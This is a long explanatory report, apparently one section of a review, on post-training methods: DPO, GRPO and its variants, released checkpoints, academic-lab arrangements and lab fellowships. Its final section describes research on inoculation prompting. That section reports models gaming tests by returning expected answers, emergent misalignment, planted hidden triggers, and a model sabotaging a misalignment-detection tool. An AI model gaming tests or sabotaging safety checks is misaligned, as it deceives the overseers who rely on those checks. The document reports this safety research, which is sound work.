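| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | Fixed pairs | After DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (January 2026) | Mistral | Fresh answers from the policy | Before DPO |
| Instella-MoE (September 2026) | AMD | Fixed pairs from Olmo 3 | After DPO |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters (October 2026) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Fresh answers from the policy | Before DPO |
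| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters (October 2026) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Fixed pairs, then fresh answers | Before DPO |

Online DPO trains a model on newly generated answers. In Mistral's version, the policy generates two answers to each prompt, a reward model estimates how likely each is to be preferred, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Mistral's engineers report that this improved agreement with human preferences significantly more than DPO on fixed pairs. It also helped with endlessly repeating answers, because the system automatically counts a looping answer as the loser.

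Xu and colleagues compared DPO on fixed pairs with online DPO on their smaller model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on fixed pairs left the score at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks reached 85.8, and following it with online DPO reached 89.6. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, online DPO by itself led to short, brittle answers, and the team had to train on fixed pairs first.

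Online DPO loses much of the original DPO's savings in computation because the policy has to generate answers throughout training and another model has to judge them. It still doesn't need PPO's value function. The Swiss team's run for the smaller model took under 12 hours on 24 machines with four chips each, equivalent to less than 12 days on one machine. The run for the larger model used 144 machines.

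DPO has lost the most ground in training reasoning models. Software can check a mathematical answer or run a program against tests, so developers can reward correct answers directly and don't need preference comparisons. GRPO suits such rewards, and *ABC-Align* (2026) calls it a standard recipe for reasoning models. According to Ettinger and colleagues, most of the recent reasoning-model projects had left out preference tuning entirely.

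A model trained only to be correct can be unpleasant to talk to. After reinforcement learning, the larger Apertus model's answers averaged 253 tokens. The preference stage raised that average to 495 and the model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 25.9 to 59.4. Some of that gain may only reflect the judge's bias towards long answers, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* also lists length bias among DPO's faults.

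All the developers in the table publish their weights, so the table reflects who discloses their methods as much as who uses DPO. Little is known about whether the leading closed labs train their own models with DPO, but OpenAI offers it to customers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO service to train GPT-4.1 mini with 438 preference pairs per pass.

### Checkpoints from every stage

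Most developers of open models release at most a base model and a finished one, which makes it hard to tell which stage of post-training caused a change in behaviour. In 2024, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington published checkpoints of Tülu 3 taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data are secret, but Olmo 3 has its own base model and public data, code and checkpoints for every stage.

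The Allen Institute is a lab too, but it is closer to a university than Meta is. Many of Olmo 3's authors also give a university affiliation, most often the University of Washington. (Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, is a core contributor, so he has a stake in the case for open data.)

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both took up academic methods quickly, including DPO, which came from Stanford. Tülu 3's preference data follows the method of UltraFeedback, a project led from Tsinghua University, in which many different models answer each prompt and a language model scores the answers. For reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 uses GRPO, which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with changes from two later papers, DAPO and Dr GRPO. One change drops any group of answers that all received the same score, because such a group would not change the model's weights.

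Olmo 3 also introduced a new way to make preference data for reasoning models, based on delta learning, the idea that the quality gap between two answers matters more than how good either one is. Further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, had made Olmo 3 worse. The team then paired each of those answers with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, and improved Olmo 3 by training it with DPO to prefer the larger model's answer. Nobody judged the pairs individually, so the team was assuming that the larger model's answer was better.

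The stage checkpoints show where the gains came from. These are scores for the seven-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
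| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in programming came from DPO, but DPO slightly worsened instruction following, where all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show that the model had improved on every test, but not which stage was responsible.

Few academic groups could produce such a series themselves. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. That figure excludes the research that led to the recipe.

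### What outsiders built

AMD used DPO to train Instella-MoE on the preference pairs that the Allen Institute had made for Olmo 3. At first this lowered the model's accuracy, because DPO disrupted the routing that sends each token to a few of the model's 64 specialised sub-networks. AMD fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load across them. On AMD's own tests, the finished model averaged 73.2, against 72.0 for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. AMD then published checkpoints for every training stage.

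The Swiss team kept about 246,000 prompts from Olmo 3's preference set for chat models and discarded all the answers and labels. They then had 24 models write new answers and a large Qwen model score them. The two projects were not entirely independent, because Valentina Pyatkin worked on both, for the Allen Institute on Olmo 3 and at ETH Zurich on Apertus 1.5.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an academic study, used Olmo 3's released post-training recipe, including 150,000 preference pairs, instead of designing its own. The study examined how text about AI in a model's early training affects its later behaviour.

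*Represented but misread* (2026) studied how post-training changes the way models use information they already represent internally. The researchers could follow the change through each stage for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, but for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 they could compare only the base model with the finished one.

Researchers can also use known training data to test methods for detecting whether a model trained on a given text. Without the data, they couldn't check the results. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for these methods based on OLMo 2, and it covers both preference data and pretraining text. *WildTrace* (2026) does similar work on Olmo 3 and includes its own DPO run on eight GPUs.

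Outsiders can also publish results that the developers might not like. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which needed no permission from the Allen Institute, tested preference pairs made from the same two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3's team had used. Training a small chat model on these pairs raised its average over seven tests by 0.17 points, compared with 3.18 for OLMo 2's older preference data, which has answers from many models. The pairs also did poorly on OLMo 2's own one-billion-parameter model, so a mismatch between model and data does not explain the result. The results suggest that a single pair of models is a poor source of data for small chat models. They don't refute delta learning for larger reasoning models, and Olmo 3's team had itself added judged pairs to the data for its chat models.

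Much of this work depends on the Allen Institute. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, used ten series of checkpoints, nine of them from the institute. If the institute stopped releasing checkpoints, researchers would have far fewer for studying what each stage of post-training does.

### Ageing data

Preference data go out of date as the model being trained changes, so Meta used mainly the newest batches for Llama 3's DPO training, although it trained the reward model on all its comparisons. Prompts seem to stay useful for longer. Olmo 3's preference set for reasoning still includes about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, all with new answers.

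Anthropic's dialogues date from 2022, and OpenAI's summary comparisons are older. Researchers keep using them partly because this makes results comparable with earlier papers. As late as October 2026, Zeng and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and the Reddit summarisation data to illustrate how much memory different methods need. That setup is fine for measuring memory, but a lab learns little about whether a new method would help a current model if the method has been tested only on models like Pythia.

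Old checkpoints stay useful longer for studying how training works, because a complete record of training matters more there than a strong model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 checkpoints from Pythia's training run, from before the first step to the last, to study how a model learns language.

### Unknown training history

The leading open studies of reinforcement learning start from models with undisclosed training data, which Ettinger and colleagues argue has undermined the research. If the test questions were in a base model's training data, further training may only bring out memorised answers. They point to studies in which meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones did. They therefore trained a version of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using questions they had checked against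 the earlier training data.

Even fully open models can depend on less open ones. The preferred answers in Olmo 3's reasoning data come from Qwen3 32B, whose training data Alibaba has not published. Apertus 1.5 uses Qwen models as judges. Researchers can inspect every preference pair behind these models but can't find out why Qwen wrote or chose a particular answer.

### Licences and access

A model's weights and training data can have different terms. Mistral releases Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but some of the questions Mistral used for reinforcement learning are proprietary. A model's licence can also set terms for models derived from it. Tülu 3's smaller version is named Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B because Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of any derived model to start with "Llama".

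A restrictive licence, such as "for research only", may keep a university's dataset out of other people's models, even those built by nonprofits or other universities. Olmo 3's team removed fine-tuning examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, and the Swiss team also excluded restrictively licensed material. Data written by a commercial model can also be restricted, because some labs forbid customers to train rival models on their models' outputs.

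Some open releases have a gate, a step users must complete before downloading. For Apertus 1.5, including the checkpoints from each stage, users must accept an acceptable-use policy. The gate also lets the developers send updates to people who run the models. None of the checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* had a gate.

Labs could also share unreleased checkpoints privately with chosen academics. None of the studies described here relied on such access; they used public weights or, in one case, OpenAI's paid service. Private access would let academics study stronger models and the training stages that companies keep private. But other groups could not repeat the work, and the lab could refuse access to academics whose earlier findings it disliked.

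## What have students and professors working inside labs produced?

Researchers working inside a lab can use its computers and its unreleased models and code. The most widely used algorithm to come out of this arrangement is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Three students helped create GRPO during internships at DeepSeek.

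### The interns' algorithm

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, while training a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Three of the paper's four core contributors did the work as interns, according to a footnote: Zhihong Shao from Tsinghua University, and Peiyi Wang and Qihao Zhu from Peking University. The fourth, Daya Guo, and the seven other authors list only DeepSeek as their affiliation. It is unclear from the paper who thought of GRPO, so the interns may share the credit with DeepSeek's permanent staff.

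Like RLOO, GRPO drops PPO's value function and compares several answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer an advantage, a number that says how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The four scores from the RLOO example, 2.0, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.4, have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantages are +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. RLOO gave +1.6, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.6.

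The two sets of numbers are so similar because the baselines are nearly the same. GRPO includes an answer's own score in the average and RLOO leaves it out, but Lambert shows that this only multiplies every advantage by a constant, which a change in the learning rate can cancel. GRPO's baseline is therefore very close to the one the Amsterdam group published in 2019. The real difference is that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. The Cohere paper on RLOO came out in the same month as the DeepSeek paper.

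GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping rule. For each token it maximises

min(ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If ε is 0.2, the policy gains nothing by making a token in a good answer more than 20% likelier before it generates new answers. Every token in an answer has the same advantage. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each answer and then over the group.

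The team trained on about 144,000 questions related to two public sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), sampling 64 answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test, although this stage of training used only English questions.

These figures compare the model before and after GRPO, so they are weak evidence about whether GRPO is better than PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a direct comparison on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, which controls how much PPO relies on its value function's predictions, was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO. But PPO is hard to tune, as Ahmadian and colleagues also found, so we can't judge from a poor result at the default setting how good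 PPO can be. It is much clearer that GRPO uses less memory than PPO.

### Checkable answers

The learned reward model that scored answers in the 2024 experiment was trained on labels of whether answers were correct, not on human preferences. But Shao and colleagues pointed out that comparing answers within a group suits reward models in general, because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers to the same question.

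DeepSeek then dropped the learned reward model for tasks where software can check the answer, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, started from a base model and received rewards only for a correct answer in the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025).

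If a reward can only be right or wrong, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation is easy to calculate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of GRPO's update is then proportional to the standard deviation itself, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct answers. For a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Relative size of update |
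|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of eight answers is correct, GRPO strongly reinforces that answer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the update for this group is 66% of the update for an evenly split group. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, it would be 44%. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates, would be all right or all wrong, so the model would learn nothing from them.

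GRPO's best-known use is therefore not preference learning in the usual sense. But the algorithm works with rewards from any source, and DeepSeek also used it more broadly. The prompts for V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024, included writing and role-playing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). These tasks have no answer key, so their rewards had to depend on some judgement of quality.

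### From one model to many

The adoption of GRPO is very well documented. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 name the algorithm and cite the paper that introduced it, and the V3 report adds that V2 used it too. Seven of the first ten authors on the R1 paper, including two of the three interns, Wang and Zhu, had also worked on DeepSeekMath.

DeepSeek was still using GRPO in December 2025, in modified form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects a bias in how GRPO estimates the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also adds a mask that leaves some answers out of an update if the policy has changed too much since it wrote them. For its 2026 model V4, DeepSeek adopted on-policy distillation, which *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes in detail. The model in training writes the answers, and a teacher model supplies probabilities for each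 next token as the target. This gives a training signal for every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole answer.

Other developers quickly adopted GRPO after R1. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 uses it. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen2.5 among the open models that confirmed GRPO's value. In mid-2026, Bay and Yearick still called it the "workhorse" of training on checkable reasoning problems.

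By then GRPO had several rivals, most of them derived from it. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, calculates one probability ratio for a whole answer, while GRPO calculates one per token. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, limits a token's weight but never cuts its contribution to zero, whereas GRPO's clipping can. Both address instability in very large models with specialised sub-networks. Lambert notes that the two methods may matter a great deal at that scale and less in small academic experiments. A university group with four GPUs might never encounter the problem.

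### A shared laboratory

GRPO didn't work nearly as well for some of the people who tried to copy it. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's result on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024 with this model. The first run with plain GRPO got 30. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and made a series of changes:

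| Training setup | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + drop groups with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The result is DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation). It changes the clipping to address a loss of variety, in which the policy's answers to a question become almost identical. With the clipping limit ε at 0.2, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 90% has no effective ceiling. Unusual reasoning steps therefore become more common only slowly, even if they lead to correct answers. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

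The change in token weights corrects a side effect of GRPO's averaging. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, long stretches of gibberish were penalized too little, and the model learned too little from good long arguments.

Dropping questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong brought the biggest gain, eight points. The team added the changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on those before it. The system keeps sampling until it fills a batch with questions that have both right and wrong answers. This takes more sampling per batch, but the model needed fewer training steps, and DAPO passed DeepSeek's score in half as many steps as DeepSeek had used.

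DAPO also removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason has to move far from its starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly reports, nine months later, that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

DAPO was organised through a joint laboratory rather than an internship. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and ByteDance's Seed team run the laboratory, called SIA-Lab. The project lead, Qiying Yu, lists the company, the university institute and the joint laboratory as affiliations. Four of the eight supervisors come from the Tsinghua side and four from ByteDance. The paper also lists the University of Hong Kong because of Guangming Sheng, who is affiliated with both the university and ByteDance. He was the lead author of the work behind verl, the training software that DAPO uses. The team released its code and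 a set of 17,000 problems.

Olmo 3's developers report using parts of DAPO. Evidence that ByteDance itself used DAPO is less direct. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the company trained large models with VAPO, which borrows DAPO's changes to the loss but restores the value function that GRPO's inventors had removed. VAPO beat both GRPO and DAPO in its developers' tests on long reasoning, so the value function proved useful, at least for a company that had the resources to train it well.

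### New York University at Meta

GRPO and DAPO are mostly used for reasoning problems with checkable answers. Two papers from Meta and New York University (NYU) are closer to ordinary preference learning, since both build on DPO. Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Weizhe Yuan, then doctoral students at NYU, list both institutions on each paper, but neither paper states what kind of position they held at Meta. Jason Weston, a senior Meta researcher, also lists both institutions.

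In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model itself as the judge instead of a separate one. The model writes new prompts, answers them, scores its answers and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, and the improved model then repeats the process. After three rounds, Llama 2 70B was better at judging answers and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4, though the benchmark's bias towards long answers may have raised its score.

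Three months later, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied the same kind of loop to reasoning, where self-rewarding had brought only modest gains. They didn't ask the model to judge itself. For each GSM8K problem the model wrote 30 solutions, a program compared the final answers with the correct one, and the researchers paired right solutions with wrong ones. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round. They trained on them with a modified DPO loss:

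loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the length of the winning solution in tokens. The extra term raises the winner's probability directly, which standard DPO does not guarantee. In the first round, standard DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, while the modified loss raised it to 73.1% on the same pairs. Three more rounds brought it to 81.6%, though the last added only half a point. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy stayed at about 12% with standard DPO and rose to 20.8% after three rounds of the new method.

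The second loss term in Llama 3's DPO training comes from this work. Meta's report cites Pang and colleagues for a "similar" term and says that it also helped keep formatting intact. Meta set the term's weight, α, to 0.2, while the NYU and Meta researchers had used 1. The adoption is well documented, but the influence is harder to judge because Meta also cites Pal and colleagues, who had published two months before Pang, for the same problem of falling probabilities. Meta's engineers might well have found a similar fix without the NYU students.

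The more ambitious idea, letting a model judge its own answers, has had less influence. Meta still paid people to compare answers for Llama 3's DPO stage. Self-judging would have changed the source of all the preference data, while a single line added to a loss function takes little work to test and is easy to remove.

### Who employs them, and who owns the work

The jobs that bring academics into labs come with different terms. Contracts vary, but the usual pattern is as follows:

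| Post | Employer | Owner of the results | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | The lab, for some months | The lab | Internal systems the project needs |
| Visiting post | Often still the university | Set by agreement | Often limited to one project |
| Joint appointment | Both | Depends on which job the work belongs to | Wide, but part-time |
| Leave | The lab, while the university holds the post open | The lab | Much the same as other staff |

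Interns have the least room to negotiate. The lab owns the code and results, usually has to approve a paper before publication, and cuts off access when the internship ends, so a student may return to university with a thesis chapter that nobody there can reproduce. For joint appointees, ownership can be unclear, since an idea they have outside working hours could belong to either employer. Careful contracts list projects in advance to avoid this problem, and a joint laboratory such as SIA-Lab can settle ownership for many people in one agreement.

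Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, took leave to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. At Berkeley, she had studied how robots can learn what people want. She co-wrote *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which a person repeatedly chooses between two simulated ways of driving, and the algorithm picks the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Her move puts an expert in preference learning in a position to influence how a frontier lab trains its models, but it is only weak evidence that the lab adopted her group's methods.

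Many younger researchers don't return to academia. The three students who led the DPO paper at Stanford all went to companies: Eric Mitchell to OpenAI, Archit Sharma to Google DeepMind and Rafael Rafailov to Thinking Machines Lab. They had become attractive to companies through work they did at the university without a lab's money, so universities can lose researchers even when they have no arrangement with a lab.

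### Why being inside helps

The most obvious advantage of working inside a lab is computing power. Pang and colleagues trained on 64 A100 chips, while the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs. Nearly everything else Pang's team needed was public, including Llama 2's weights and all three sets of questions. Reasoning models need even more computing power. Zhou and colleagues put R1's post-training at about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or more than four years on four of those chips.

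A method that an intern develops inside a lab runs on the lab's own code from the start, so the engineers can try it on the next model without rebuilding it. They also trust the results more because the intern used their tests. When the method breaks at a larger scale, they can ask its inventors for help in person.

ByteDance's trouble with GRPO gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Its engineers had the formula, the same base model and plenty of computing power, but their first serious attempt still scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result. Differences in data or settings may explain some of that gap. But if a large company can fall that far short when working from a paper, a lab that reads about a method from an outside university group will probably need a long time to benefit from it.

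Labs choose interns who already look promising and assign them problems the lab wants solved, so their work would be more likely to end up in a model even if access made no difference. DeepSeek might also have arrived at GRPO without its interns, since others were already working with nearly the same baseline.

### What universities lose and get back

An internship causes a university little disruption. The student is away for some months, and often returns with better engineering skills and a clearer idea of which problems matter at scale. A professor's leave disrupts more. A doctorate takes about five years, so a professor who is away for two can miss a large part of a student's training, and colleagues have to take over the professor's courses. The professor may also resign at the end, after the university has kept the post open.

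The best evidence on the wider damage covers the years before the RLHF boom. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money. Start-ups are an odd measure of teaching, but the result suggests that students lose something when experts leave. The supply of replacements has shrunk too. Stanford HAI's 2024 index reported that 70.7% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 40.9% in 2011, while the share going to academia fell by about half, to 20%.

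Universities do learn from labs' work when the labs publish it. Because DeepSeek published GRPO, Zhou and colleagues, statisticians at four universities in China and Britain, could work out why it performs so well. They proved that GRPO's estimate of how to change the weights belongs to a well-understood family of averages called U-statistics. With enough sampled answers, GRPO does about as well as an ideal algorithm that knows the true expected reward at every step. They also derived a rule for how many answers to sample and found that the best number doesn't depend on the training budget, so a university can find it in a short run.

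The work that labs publish is often incomplete, as the DAPO team found, and the missing details tend to be the practical ones a student would learn by working in the lab. Universities get those details only if the people who know them return or work in both places. At SIA-Lab, the Tsinghua supervisors could work with ByteDance's engineers on DAPO while keeping their university posts.

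## What have lab-run fellowships produced?

Fellows have mentors at a lab but, unlike interns, usually work without access to its internal systems. The best-documented result so far is inoculation prompting, which fellows at Anthropic worked on in 2025. Anthropic says it uses the method in training Claude. Inoculation prompting helps developers cope with flawed training signals, including biased preference labels. It is not a preference-learning algorithm in the narrow sense, as DPO is, and fellowships do not seem to have produced one yet.

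### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic started its Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work with its researchers for six months. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and they now stay for four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor.

For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That is roughly $127,000 over four months, excluding mentors' time. At the Amazon price quoted in the 2024 survey of academic computing, $15,000 a month would reserve about eleven A100 chips, while the typical academic in that survey had four GPUs. Fellows have more computing power than most doctoral students but much the same choice of models, because they work mostly with public APIs and open models.

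Applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience, and past fellows include physicists and cybersecurity specialists, so the programme is only partly a link to universities. Most of its research areas, such as interpretability and defence against misuse, are not closely related to preference learning. That may change with the January 2027 cohort, which has a separate reinforcement learning track, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertises the programme to its students.

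Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. In its advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The differences may not reflect worse results, because some people turn down offers, some papers are never published, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by cohort.

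The high hiring rate is partly by design. In the same advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who would be interested in a full-time role there, so the four-month fellowship also lets it assess potential hires.

OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship in April 2026, also as a pilot. On paper the two programmes are quite similar:

| | Anthropic Fellows Program (2026 cohorts) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
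|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other computing support |
| Models | Mostly public APIs and open models | No access to internal systems |
| Workplace | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote |
| Expected result | Public output, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

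The OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships both use the research centre Constellation in Berkeley, which also handles Anthropic's applications. They differ most clearly on internal access, which OpenAI rules out, while Anthropic says only that fellows will "primarily" use outside infrastructure. OpenAI's first fellows have until February to finish, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

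Someone inside OpenAI will need to try any useful results on the company's own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed three teams that might have done this: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Other OpenAI staff still work on safety and will mentor the fellows, but the closures may leave fewer people with time to take up a fellow's method.

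### Inoculation prompting

Developers often know that their training data reward something they don't want. For example, a dataset of programming problems might include many solutions that pass the tests without solving the problem. If a function is supposed to find the smallest prime divisor of a number, and the test checks that the answer for 10 is 2, the solution might return 2 every time. A model trained on such data learns to cheat. The usual remedy is to clean the data or write better tests, which can be expensive.

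Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead left the cheating solutions unchanged and added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that would pass only the given test. After training, they tested the model without the instruction, and it cheated less than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts.

They suggest this works because the instruction already makes the model likely to cheat, which leaves less for training to change. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the training answer. In a simplified case with two possible answers, the push towards the training answer is proportional to 1 − p. If the model cheats 5% of the time on an ordinary prompt, a cheating example produces a loss of 3.0 and a push of 0.95. If the model already cheats 90% of the time when told to, the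 loss is 0.11 and the push is 0.10. The model still learns whatever else the examples teach, such as correct Python syntax, because the instruction does not make those parts easier to predict.

The team tested this in four settings, each with data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit:

| Task | Model | Bad habit in the data | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen 2 7B base | Returning the expected test answer | Two of four prompts beat the untrained model, though every training solution cheated |
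| Rating restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Always telling users they are right | Most prompts that treated the user as correct reduced false agreement |
| Arguing on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Persuading people by insulting them | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

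The last row compares inoculation with a simpler method that trains on unchanged prompts and adds a safety instruction only when the model is in use. Inoculation generally did better than that method in the other settings too. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the programming language C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use does not by itself explain the effect.

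Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter a lot. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. To choose a prompt without training a model on each candidate, the team measured how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behavior before training. In four cases, the correlation between this measure and the prompt's later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen base model, no prompt produced any cheating before training, but some still worked as inoculation.

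Wichers and colleagues also note that developers have to know about the bad habit in advance and that longer training can weaken the protection. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked for it. Inoculating data that contained no bad habit did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, but it made the model trained on Reddit posts worse at following instructions.

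### Who worked on it

Only two of the paper's 11 authors, Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar, were Anthropic fellows. Wichers ran the main experiments and Ebtekar developed the theory. Five others came from MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a separate programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Three of the MATS scholars built the proof of concept, and the other two advised on ideas and experiments. The mathematics setting was adapted from earlier work led by Ariana Azarbal, one of the MATS scholars. MATS can therefore bring people into a lab's research without the lab selecting or employing them. The other four authors were advisers: two Anthropic employees, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, and one person each from Constellation and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

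Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had the same idea independently, and their paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. They also used the method against hidden triggers planted in training data, and against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

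The groups discovered the overlap too late to merge their projects. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they agreed to publish together under one name, which Daniel Tan's group had proposed. The announcement also mentions that the first paper on emergent misalignment had found that training a model on insecure code did not make it misbehave more widely if the prompts asked for such code for teaching purposes. The new papers turned this effect into a general method.

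### Anthropic's use in training Claude

The fellows had tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models. In November 2025, a month after their paper, Anthropic published a test of it with reinforcement learning, using programming environments from its own production training. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then let it learn to exploit them. The model then also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model, asked to help with code for the safety study itself, wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

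Ordinary preference training with RLHF did not solve the problem. The model then seemed well behaved in chat but still misbehaved in programming tasks, which made the problem harder to notice. Adding a line that encouraged cheating to the training prompts worked much better. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder line, saying the task was just to make the grading script pass, reduced the other misbehaviour equally well and was less likely to encourage cheating. Anthropic recommended the milder wording to other developers and said it had begun using the technique in training Claude.

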